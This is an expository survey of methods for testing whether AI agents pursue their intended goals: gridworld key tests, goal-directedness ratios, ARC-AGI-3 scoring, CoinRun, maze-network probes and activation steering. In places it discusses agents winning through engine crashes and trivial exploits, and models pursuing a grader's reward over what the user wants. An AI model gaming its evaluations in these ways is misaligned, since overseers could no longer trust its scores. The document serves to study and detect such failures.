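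## Testing language-model agents in gridworlds and unfamiliar games

One generator produced all of CoinRun's training levels, so an evaluator can list which features correlated with the coin. Nobody can make such a list for a language model, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text before it plays its first game, and almost any pattern in that text could act as a proxy for the intended goal. A language-model agent also reads the intended goal in a prompt or has to work it out while playing, whereas a maze agent learns it from reward.

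Most evaluators can't retrain a large model with different data, so they vary the prompt and the level. They pick one habit the model might have, build a level where the habit would show, and compare the model's behavior there with its behavior on an otherwise identical level.

### A stated goal and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, in text-based gridworlds. They explained the symbols in the prompt and told the model to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. They showed the model the whole grid, and it chose one move at a time.

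The experiment showed the model the whole grid to control for skill. In trials with parts of the grid hidden, the model retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same. Failures in those grids would have been weak evidence about either model's goal.

Arghal and colleagues first compared the model's performance on 300 grids with its performance on equally hard altered copies. They rotated or mirrored each grid, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the success rate or the share of optimal moves. They conclude that the model's behavior depends on the task, not on incidental features of the layout.

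The test may not support that conclusion. A model with a habit of moving right would do better in grids with the goal on the right than in their mirror images, but worse in grids with the goal on the left. If the generator placed goals on each side equally often, these differences would cancel out, and a test of whether they were consistently in one direction would miss the habit. Grouping the grids by goal direction before comparing them would reveal it.

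The tests with keys are more informative. In one grid, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it fetched the key in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

The 75 percent figure should be compared with a base rate of about 50 percent for random mistakes, because two of the four directions in an open grid usually bring the agent closer to the key. The model also made few mistakes, since over 97 percent of its moves were optimal.

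In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs and reached the goal in 71.4 percent. In a control grid with the same walls, start and goal but no key, it reached the goal in 75.5 percent of runs. Only the difference between the two success rates can be due to the key, so most of the failures were ordinary navigation failures. These rates match 70 and 74 successes in 98 runs, a difference small enough to be chance.

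The control could also have shown how strongly the key attracted the model if Arghal and colleagues had reported how often the model took the same path without the key. The model took the path with the key in 67.3 percent of 98 runs, clearly more than the half or so expected if it had no preference. But a model that tends to go up before it goes right might favour one path anyway. The researchers do report that routes with and without the key shared about 66 percent of their squares on average. That figure also lacks a baseline, because the model chooses its moves partly at random and two runs in the same grid would differ too.

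Both paths are optimal in this non-distinguishing level, so even a strong preference for one would not reduce the model's reward. The grid with the useless key and no door is the better test of whether the model will give up reward for a key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the stated goal. The agent in Keys and Chests had a more direct reason to value keys, because they had led to reward in its training. The language model may simply have been responding to its prompt, which explained keys and doors even when the grid had no door, and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. Deleting that passage, or replacing the key with a meaningless symbol, would show whether the attraction came from the prompt or from training.

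### Comparing a model with its own best performance

A model that misses a stated goal may lack the skill or may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by predicting how well a model would do if it made full use of its abilities. Their measure is

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

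where R_actual is the model's average return, R_random is the return from random choices, and R_capable is the predicted return. A value of 1 means that the model did as well as its skills allow, even if it made mistakes. A value of 0 means that it did no better than chance, and a value above 1 means that the evaluator underestimated its skills.

In one task, the model has three to five blocks and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. The evaluation goes as follows:

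1. In a separate test, ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors over many runs.
2. Take the true heights from the tower task, add errors drawn from that record, and pick the two blocks that then look tallest. The average height of these towers over 10,000 repetitions is R_capable.
3. Pick two blocks at random instead to get R_random.
4. Average the heights of the towers that the model really built to get R_actual.

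With five blocks, two random ones make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 17.3 but only reaches 16.8. Its score is (16.8 − 15) / (17.3 − 15), or 0.78.

Taking too few measurements is an easy way to lose those 5 millimetres. If two blocks are 9.5 and 8.5 centimetres high, one reading of each puts them in the wrong order about 22 percent of the time. Averaging four readings of each reduces this to about 6 percent.

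That is largely what happened. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and didn't take them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it, so they scored lower.

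Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, and the models are long out of date, so the scores matter less than the method. They also tested a rival explanation, that models get worse as a conversation grows longer, by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length wasn't the main cause. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't close the gap.

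The ratio is sensitive to small differences. With three blocks, the two tallest exceed a random pair by only 1.25 centimetres on average, so a shortfall of 2.5 millimetres lowers the score by about 0.2. With five blocks, the same shortfall lowers it by about 0.1. The method also assumes that the model can combine the subtasks. If it can't, poor planning will look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though some tasks needed a hint in the prompt.

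A low score shows that the model didn't fully pursue the stated goal, but not what it pursued instead. Developers often train models to keep answers short, and a model that values brevity would take few measurements. To test for this, an evaluator needs a second score for the suspected goal, just as a maze test needs a proxy return.

### Scoring intent apart from execution

Many games don't divide neatly into subtasks, so evaluators also look at what the agent was trying to do when it failed. *GameWorld* sorts failures in its 34 browser games into four kinds. In perception failures, the agent misreads the screen. In fine-grained action failures, it has the right intention but mistimes a jump or holds a key too long. In memory failures, it forgets what it has tried and repeats itself. Instruction-following failures include making illegal moves, ignoring parts of the instruction, and drifting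 from the objective on long runs.

Of these, only drift and ignored instructions could indicate a wrong goal. Illegal moves are a different problem, and they made up less than 0.1 percent of proposed actions for 15 of the 18 combinations of model and control method. Counting drift separately would therefore be useful, but the analysis gives examples without frequencies. The overall scores don't show how often drift occurred either, because either a wrong goal or poor timing could have caused any given failure. The best agent completed 21.2 percent of tasks, compared with 55.3 percent for a person new to the games.

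The benchmark reads each game's internal state rather than screenshots, and in its Mario game that state includes the coins collected, the player's position and the progress through the level. An evaluator could therefore instruct the agent to collect coins in one run and to reach the end in another, then compute both returns from the same log.

*RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated-robot benchmark built around separate scores for intent and execution. Neural networks control the robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The Intent Score measures whether the robot aims for the right object, place or action, and the Execution Score measures whether it then completes that step.

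The benchmark also avoids scenes that reveal the task, which the prepared Minecraft scenes for *Game-TARS* may have done. Guo and colleagues measure how uncertain the task remains given the scene, using conditional entropy. It is 3.78 bits in their training data and 0.88 bits in LIBERO, an established robotics benchmark. This is equivalent to about 14 equally likely tasks per scene in RoboFollow and fewer than two in LIBERO.

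The table shows results for the model π0.5 in scenes where the instruction identifies an object by properties such as colour and size. The last column gives execution divided by intent, which is roughly how often the robot finished a step once it had chosen correctly.

| Test | Intent | Execution | Execution / intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Objects swap places | 77.5% | 69.4% | 90% |
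| New combinations of familiar words | 32.4% | 24.6% | 76% |
| Both changes | 34.2% | 26.7% | 78% |

Motor skill declined somewhat, but accuracy in choosing the object declined much more. Swapping objects had an even larger effect in scenes about spatial relations, such as "to the left of", where the intent score of an earlier model, π0, fell from 98.2 percent to zero.

The robots did use language to some extent. With an empty instruction, π0.5's intent score in the familiar spatial scenes dropped from 99.1 to 16 percent. Guo and colleagues suggest that the models treat an instruction as a label for a task they have learned, without connecting its words to the objects in view.

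A low intent score can mean that either the goal or a skill failed. The vision-and-language network inside π0.5 answered only 3 of 20 questions about objects in the scene, so the robot may have been unable to find what the instruction described. Another robot, whose network had answered 19 of 20 before robot training, had an intent score of only 6.3 percent when objects swapped places. Good scene recognition at the start was not enough, though it may have worsened during robot training. Counting how often a robot reaches for the object's old location would give the missing proxy return. If the robot reliably picks up whatever is there, it has kept its motor skills and is pursuing a location.

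### When nobody states the goal

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 original turn-based games, 25 of them public, in which the agent also gets no specific instruction. The prompt tells it to win, but not what winning involves. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as pictures of keys, so the agent can't guess the rules from other games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two finished.

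In FT09, for example, small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Clicking a tile changes its colour. The player has to discover all of this by experiment.

The score rewards doing so in few moves. If a good human player needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the total weight of the levels the agent completed, so an agent that finishes the first three levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 percent. An agent that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25 percent, although it must have worked out more of the game. A low score can therefore mean that the agent misunderstood the goal, misunderstood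 the controls, or understood both but explored slowly.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent on the foundation's private games. Later scores on the public games are far higher, but they depend heavily on the harness, the program that presents the screen to the model, stores notes and controls when the model is called. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 38.3 percent in a simple harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both reach 100 percent in harnesses developed under human guidance.

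The foundation doesn't accept scores on public games as a measure of general ability, because developers can study those games. It demonstrated the problem with a program that scores 100 percent by replaying human moves, which takes no understanding of the goal. As a partial remedy, Lehmann and Vahdati had models write their own harnesses, revise them twice after seeing results from five public games, and then play the other 20. The revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the five games but by only 2.8 on the other 20, a gain that could be due to chance.

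ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can infer a goal, not whether it keeps one from training. No earlier reward taught the agent what winning means in these games, so it has no trained goal to misgeneralize. A wrong guess about the goal can still look like goal misgeneralization from the outside. An agent that wrongly believes it has to make all the tiles in FT09 the same colour might do so very efficiently without winning. Because the error comes from a false belief, the agent should change course once somebody tells it the real rule.

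A simple control is to run the same game with the win condition stated. An agent that fails without the win condition and succeeds with it had the skill but couldn't infer the goal. If it fails in both cases, it lacks a skill the game needs. If it repeats the win condition correctly but still pursues a different goal, such as making every tile the same colour, it is probably following a habit instead of the instruction.

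An agent's failures are easier to diagnose when it writes down its guesses. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that lists possible win conditions in ordinary language and turns its current favourite into a test that a program can run. The system also writes a program that predicts the effect of each action. It then plans a route to a state that should win and compares each prediction with what happens. If the system reaches the predicted state but the level doesn't end, its win condition was wrong. If it doesn't reach that state, it has misunderstood how the game works. Opus 4.8 scored 78.4 percent on the public games with this system and 1.5 percent without it.

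Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters six sample runs of a game with the code name SC25, and the model mistook it for StarCraft II. A model a third of that size produced guesses too vague to test, such as "player wins based on actions". Both models received little more than whether the game was over and how many levels they had passed. An agent that acted on the StarCraft guess would pursue a false win condition because of poor information and weak reasoning.

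### Wins that need no understanding

A win doesn't prove that the agent worked out the goal. Liew reports that trivial methods can win all 25 public games. Ten can supposedly be won with a single blind action, and eight by repeating one action between 50 and 200 times. In 18 games, a click with empty coordinates crashes the game engine, and the software around it reports the crash as a win.

The crash is a fault in one local version of the software, and Liew hasn't confirmed that it works on the competition server. It may also explain many of the single-action wins. If one ordinary action could win each of ten games, an agent acting at random for 200 steps would probably have won at least one, but Liew's random agent won none. In all four FT09 runs that Liew examined, the software logged an error just before the supposed win, and a single click could hardly satisfy all the game's colour rules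 over several levels.

The scores from Liew's own agent need the same caution. The agent won 4 of 25 games and scored 0.2116, which is exactly 4 × 1.15² / 25. Each won game therefore received 1.15², the highest possible score for a single level, without the official cap. With the cap, four complete wins would give at most 0.16.

The wins from repeated actions are harder to dismiss. The foundation checked that random play for up to a million steps couldn't pass any level after the introductory one, but random play almost never repeats one key 50 times in a row, so the check could have missed these wins. Replaying the moves on the official service would show whether they also win there. Lehmann and Vahdati replayed their own recorded games this way to check that the local and official scores agreed.

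Liew didn't try these tricks on the private games and expects them to transfer poorly. It is safest to treat a reported win on the public games as weak evidence of goal inference until someone has checked how the agent won. Later levels can help with this check because they combine rules from earlier levels in new layouts. An agent that has understood the goal should need fewer experiments there than one that won by accident, which has to start again.

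### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

Reinforcement learning may give a language model the broader proxy goal of doing whatever earns a high grade. In ordinary tasks, this leads to the same behaviour as doing what the user wants. An evaluator could separate the two by changing the model's beliefs instead of the game level. For example, the evaluator could teach the model that its grader rewards one thing and its user wants another, then see which it does.

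An evaluator could control for skill by choosing a level in which the model can reach a coin and a gem equally easily. The evaluator would then teach one copy of the model that the grader counts coins and the user wants gems, and teach a second copy the reverse. If the model's goal is to collect coins, both copies would do so, but if its goal is a high grade, the second copy would collect gems instead.

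Each copy also has to state the new beliefs correctly when asked, since a copy that never learned them can't act on them. It has to collect either object when told to, because teaching it the beliefs could have made it worse at the game. The teaching material shouldn't include examples of a model acting on the beliefs, or the copy might imitate them regardless of its goal.

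## What behaviour leaves undecided and what a network's internals add

Evaluators usually infer an agent's goal from its choices, but more than one goal will fit any set of choices they record. Testing the agent on a new level can rule out some of these goals. The network's internals may provide more evidence, such as which objects the network represents and which screens it assigns high value.

### Two reasons why several goals fit

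Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward it seems to maximise. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why the answer is never unique.

Representational unidentifiability comes from how people write rewards down. An agent that values four squares at 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves just like one that values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns the first list into the second without changing which route is best. A reward that is the same everywhere is an extreme case. It makes every policy optimal, so no experiment can rule it out. Amin and Singh consider this kind of ambiguity superficial, but their argument assumes that play never ends. In CoinRun, touching the coin ends the episode, so adding 1 to the reward for every step would give the agent a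 reason to avoid the coin.

Experimental unidentifiability, the more serious kind, arises when two goals lead to the same behaviour in every environment tested so far but would not elsewhere. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also put a smaller value on square y, which lies on one of those paths. Moving the walls so that y is 4 steps away and x is 11 can settle the question. If the agent then goes to y, it must value y. Assuming the agent stays where it stops and a discount factor of 0.8, as in Amin and Singh's simulations, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent, of x.

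An experimenter who could freely choose where every action leads would need surprisingly few experiments. The procedure has two stages:

1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of squares, and keep halving the list of candidates until only the best and the worst square remain.
2. For every other square, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent, which gives the value of the square.

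Each experiment can test many squares at once, so about 20 experiments are enough to measure the rewards of 100 squares to within 1 percent of the full range. Someone who can only move walls has less control. In Amin and Singh's simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, where the largest reward was 10, even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 for at least one square.

The method assumes that the agent acts optimally for one fixed reward in every environment. Arghal and colleagues think this assumption is unlikely to hold for language-model agents. It is also doubtful for trained game agents, because a network may behave optimally in its training levels and inconsistently outside them.

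### How far behaviour can predict behaviour

An evaluator may need only some assurance about what an agent won't do in a new environment, rather than its full reward function. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out when past behaviour can give that assurance. They assume that the agent has an internal model of cause and effect, that the model correctly predicts what each decision does in the training environment, and that the agent chooses whatever it expects to work best. They call an agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision in the new environment, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

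In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. It then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In training, 40 percent of patients had that blood pressure without the drug. A worked for all of them and B for half, so they contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to A's lead across the whole group. The data don't show how well either treatment would work for the other 60 percent at that blood pressure, so the system could believe anything about them. Those beliefs could shift A's lead by up to 0.6 in either direction, to anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. The observer therefore can't rule out the system choosing either treatment.

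The range is narrower when the new condition was common in training. If the condition never occurred, as with a coin halfway along a CoinRun level, the range runs from −1 to 1 and past behaviour rules out nothing. Watching the agent in several environments helps narrow the range, but if the agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision.

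These calculations also assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. If the agent has a proxy goal whose relation to the measured outcome is unknown, A's advantage could again be anything from −1 to 1. If the proxy counts at least 90 percent of truly good outcomes as good, the range is −0.64 to 0.82, which is wider than before but still informative.

These limits concern what an observer can prove, so they allow for every internal model that fits the data, however strange. Real networks learn some goals more readily than others, which is why *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* could often predict a maze agent's preferences from its training history.

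### The same ambiguity in training

Training sees only the training levels, so it faces the same problem as the observer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines goal-environment ambiguity in these terms. If σ is a distribution of levels and S is the set of distributions used in training, the environment is ambiguous between the training objective U and another goal Ũ when

argmax_π E_σ[U] = argmax_π E_σ[Ũ] for every σ in S

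A level is ambiguous in the 2026 sense if exactly the same policies are optimal for the intended goal and the proxy goal. This is stricter than Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition of a non-distinguishing level, which allows some policies to be optimal only for the intended goal. For example, suppose a maze has two equally short routes to the cheese, and the proxy goal is "reach the cheese by the left-hand route". The level is non-distinguishing, because every policy that is optimal for the proxy also gets the cheese as fast as possible. But it isn't ambiguous in the 2026 sense, because taking the right-hand route is optimal only for the intended goal.

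Ambiguity is dangerous when the two goals "substantially diverge", meaning that under some other distribution every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly on U. The paper's impossibility result then applies to any training method that does not favour one equally capable agent over another. The result leaves open whether a method that also inspects the network could do better.

### Three goals that fit the same CoinRun runs

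An agent that runs to a coin at the right-hand end of every level could be trying to touch the coin, reach the tall wall behind it, or keep moving right. These goals make different predictions in other levels:

| Level | Touch the coin | Reach the end wall | Keep moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, as in training | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Coin on a ledge halfway | Climbs to the coin | Runs on to the wall | Runs on to the wall |
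| No coin, and a wall the agent can pass through | No clear prediction | Stays at the wall | Passes through |
| Coin on a ledge and a wall the agent can pass through | Climbs to the coin | Stays at the wall | Passes through |

Moving the coin separates "touch the coin" from the other two goals but can't separate those two from each other. The last level separates all three, but it makes two changes at once, so an unexpected result would be harder to explain.

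Langosco and colleagues ran the test with a permeable wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time kept moving right and passed through. The 95 percent Wilson interval for its rate of passing through is 97 to 100 percent. The researchers conclude that the agent was following "move right" rather than "move to the wall".

The test supports that reading but doesn't quite prove it. An agent heading for the wall might still have been pressing "right" when it arrived, because training episodes ended at the coin and it had never needed to learn how to stop at a wall. But it should then have turned back, and this agent carried on.

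Behaviour that fits the goal "move right" may also fit other goals, such as "get as far from the start as possible". A level that starts at the right-hand side and opens to the left would distinguish these two goals, but the agent has had little practice at running left. If it got stuck, the evaluator would learn little about its goal.

### What the critic values

Behavioural tests like these work only after someone has thought of the right level to test. Evidence from inside the network would be most useful if it could point to a problem earlier, when the agent has played only its training levels.

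The CoinRun agent was trained with an actor-critic method, and the critic is an obvious part of it to examine. The actor chooses the moves, while the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses those estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 screens from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, but the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

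The permeable wall then revealed a mismatch between the agent's critic and its actor. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor went straight past that point. The critic therefore seems to assign the highest value to being at the wall, while the actor moves right. This mismatch was possible because training never took the agent beyond the wall, where the difference would have mattered.

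Checking the critic could have given a warning before any test with a moved coin. An evaluator could erase the coin from recorded training screens and compare the critic's estimates with and without it. If the estimates don't change, the critic isn't using the coin.

But the warning would be hard to interpret. When the coin is always in the same place, position alone predicts the reward, so a critic can be accurate without detecting the coin. An actor that did seek the coin could have been trained with such a critic. In this case the warning would also have pointed to the wrong proxy, the wall. The reverse result would be no more reliable, since Langosco and colleagues note that an agent could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true values. An insensitive critic is a good reason to build a distinguishing level, but the level is still needed to test which goal the agent learned.

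### Saliency maps and policies that people can read

A saliency map shades the pixels that most influence a network's output. Langosco and colleagues made such maps for the critic, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They found it hard to interpret the direction of the influence, since buzzsaws, which kill the agent, sometimes seemed to raise the critic's estimate. They could not rule out from the maps alone that the coin mattered somewhat. Comparing screens with and without the coin was more informative because it measured the effect of removing the whole object.

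Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that saliency maps for a Pong agent were misleading. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, roughly what a person would watch, even though the agent relied on the opponent's paddle. As an early warning, they were worse than no maps, because an evaluator who relied on them would have approved the agent.

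What exposed the shortcut was a different kind of agent, built so that people can follow its decisions:

1. It starts from a list of the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and colour.
2. It calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed, from a list that a person has chosen.
3. A small neural network learns to pick actions from these relations.
4. The researchers convert that network into a decision tree, a series of simple tests that ends in an action.

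The Pong agent's decisions turned out to depend on the opponent's paddle. The researchers then removed the distance between the two paddles from the list of relations, which forced the agent to use the ball.

Of the methods discussed here, a readable policy gives the clearest early warning, because nobody has to guess which level would expose the problem. The decision trees in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* allow the same kind of check. If no test in the tree refers to the goal's position, the agent can't be following the goal when the goal moves.

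In their experiments with this approach, Delfosse and colleagues supplied the object list from a separate program, and people had to decide which relations might matter. The tree also explains only the agent it belongs to. A network that learns the same game from pixels may use other cues, and IMPALA's performance did fall much less than that of other algorithms when the opponent behaved differently. For ordinary networks, Blüml and colleagues argue that altering the game is the only way to expose a shortcut explicitly. Even a readable tree shows only which cues an agent uses, not whether any of them amounts to a goal.

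### Signals for the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals inside a 3.5-million-parameter maze network trained by Langosco and colleagues. In its training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in a 5-by-5 region in the top right corner.

The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point, so it wasn't simply seeking the corner. Three distances, two of them between the cheese and the point where the routes split, predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the mouse would get the cheese, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would.

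Straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the mouse's choice even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. If the mouse weighed the value of the cheese against the effort of reaching it, only walking distance would affect its choice. Instead, the mouse seems to respond to cheese that looks close, even if it is behind a wall. This is hard to reconcile with Amin and Singh's method, which explains all behaviour by one fixed reward. Mini and colleagues instead describe the network as having several goals that depend on context.

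About halfway through the network, its activity is arranged in 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of the channels, the strongest activity followed the cheese wherever the researchers put it. To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. This suggests that the channels affect behaviour mainly by encoding the cheese's position, though they carry some other information too.

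The researchers could also partly steer the mouse. When they raised one of the 32,768 values at that stage, in a single channel, the mouse often headed for the matching place in the maze. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability of each step along the direct route to the chosen square was 0.65, or 0.70 when they changed all 11 channels. At 0.65 per step, a mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1 percent of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

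Another technique was to record how the presence of cheese changed the network's activity, then subtract that difference while the mouse played. This made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the difference had no effect. Subtracting it often had the same effect as removing the cheese from view, so the subtraction seems to have changed what the mouse perceived more than how much it valued cheese. Adding a similar difference for the top right corner drew the mouse towards that corner, but subtracting the difference didn't keep the mouse away.

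These experiments are strong evidence that the mouse can recognise cheese in unfamiliar places, which is hard to establish with a behavioural test. When the mouse runs to the corner instead, it can't be because the network is unable to detect cheese. But the channels would have failed as an early warning. An evaluator who found 11 cheese detectors and showed that they influence behaviour might well have concluded that the mouse was pursuing the cheese, yet the same network missed the cheese in more than a quarter of the test mazes. Mini and colleagues also chose this network because they already knew that its goal had misgeneralized.

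### Reading a language model's map and plan

Arghal and colleagues studied the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B as the model moved through text gridworlds. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict facts about the situation from that activity, including some that predicted what was in each cell of the grid. On 11-by-11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer was right for 75.7 percent of cells, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. The hidden-layer probe placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but was much less reliable about walls.

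A map decoded from a model's internals could help separate false beliefs from wrong goals. A model that misses the goal because its map places the goal one square too far left has a different fault from a model that has the right location and goes elsewhere. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

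That figure needs a base rate, because a random mistake will sometimes be the right move on an inaccurate map. Such chance matches are most likely in open grids, where two directions are often equally good, and these grids also had some of the highest percentages. Pairing each mistake with a map decoded from a different grid would show how often matches occur by chance. Across grid sizes, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, at about 87 percent against 82.5 percent. The researchers attribute this gap to requiring the probe to name a single square for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares, more of the moves fitted the decoded maps.

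Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time before the model reasoned about the grid and 66.5 percent afterwards. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 percent of cases. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1 percent of the time, but guessing only between the two moves in the general direction of the goal would do so about 3 percent of the time. The evidence for a detailed plan is therefore weaker than the comparison with random guessing suggests.

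It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probes decode. The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent had moved. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes worked, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the grid symbols or just before the answer.

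The probes for the agent, the goal, walls and open squares would not have predicted that the model would go after useless keys, because a model that does this can still represent the goal's location accurately. The plan probe is more promising. If it showed a route to the key before the model moved, an evaluator could predict the detour, but only in a grid that already contained a useless key.

### Asking for help

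An agent's uncertainty might also be a sign that it is in an unfamiliar situation. In the CoinRun experiment, Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of uncertainty for deciding when the agent should ask the expert for help. For example, the agent might ask whenever the probability of its most likely move fell below the 20th percentile of the values seen in training. All five measures helped, and none was significantly better than the others.

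However, the agent usually asked too late. It rarely asked at the coin in the middle of the level and mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. This makes sense for an agent that has learned to move right, because the coin doesn't make it uncertain about its next move, but reaching the wall when the level hasn't ended does. Uncertainty about actions can reveal that an agent doesn't know how to continue, but an agent that is confident about the wrong goal has no reason to ask. The late timing probably also explains why asking at random moments worked better.

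Later work has not found a dependable rule. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including some from Procgen. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible policy.

Their method for choosing a rule before deployment may also miss wrong goals. They simulate deployment using only training levels. They train a weaker copy of the agent on fewer of these levels and use the original agent as the expert. The copy fails because it lacks skill. In CoinRun, both agents would try to reach the right-hand end, so nothing in the simulation would favour a rule that detects a wrong goal.

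Trinh and colleagues suspect that the CoinRun agent doesn't represent the coin at all. They trained two controllers on the altered levels to decide when the expert should take over. The controller given the screen image called the expert in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller given only the activity in the agent's second-to-last layer called the expert in 6.1 percent of steps when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent. It seemed to respond to ledges instead. This evidence is indirect, because the controller did well by responding to ledges and may not have needed to detect the coin. An earlier layer could also contain information about the coin that the second-to-last layer lacks.

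The contrast with the maze network may come from training. The cheese's position varied within 25 squares, so the mouse had to look for it, while the coin was always in the same place. Langosco and colleagues also trained a network with the cheese fixed in the corner square. Checking that network for cheese detectors would test this explanation.

A direct probe could test the suspicion about the coin. An evaluator would paste coins into various places on recorded screens, feed the screens to the network, and train a classifier to locate the coin from the activity in each layer. If no layer contained information about the coin, the agent couldn't be heading for it, and the evaluator would learn this before the agent played any altered level. Locating the coin wouldn't show that the agent pursues it, since the maze network tracks its cheese and still sometimes runs to the corner.
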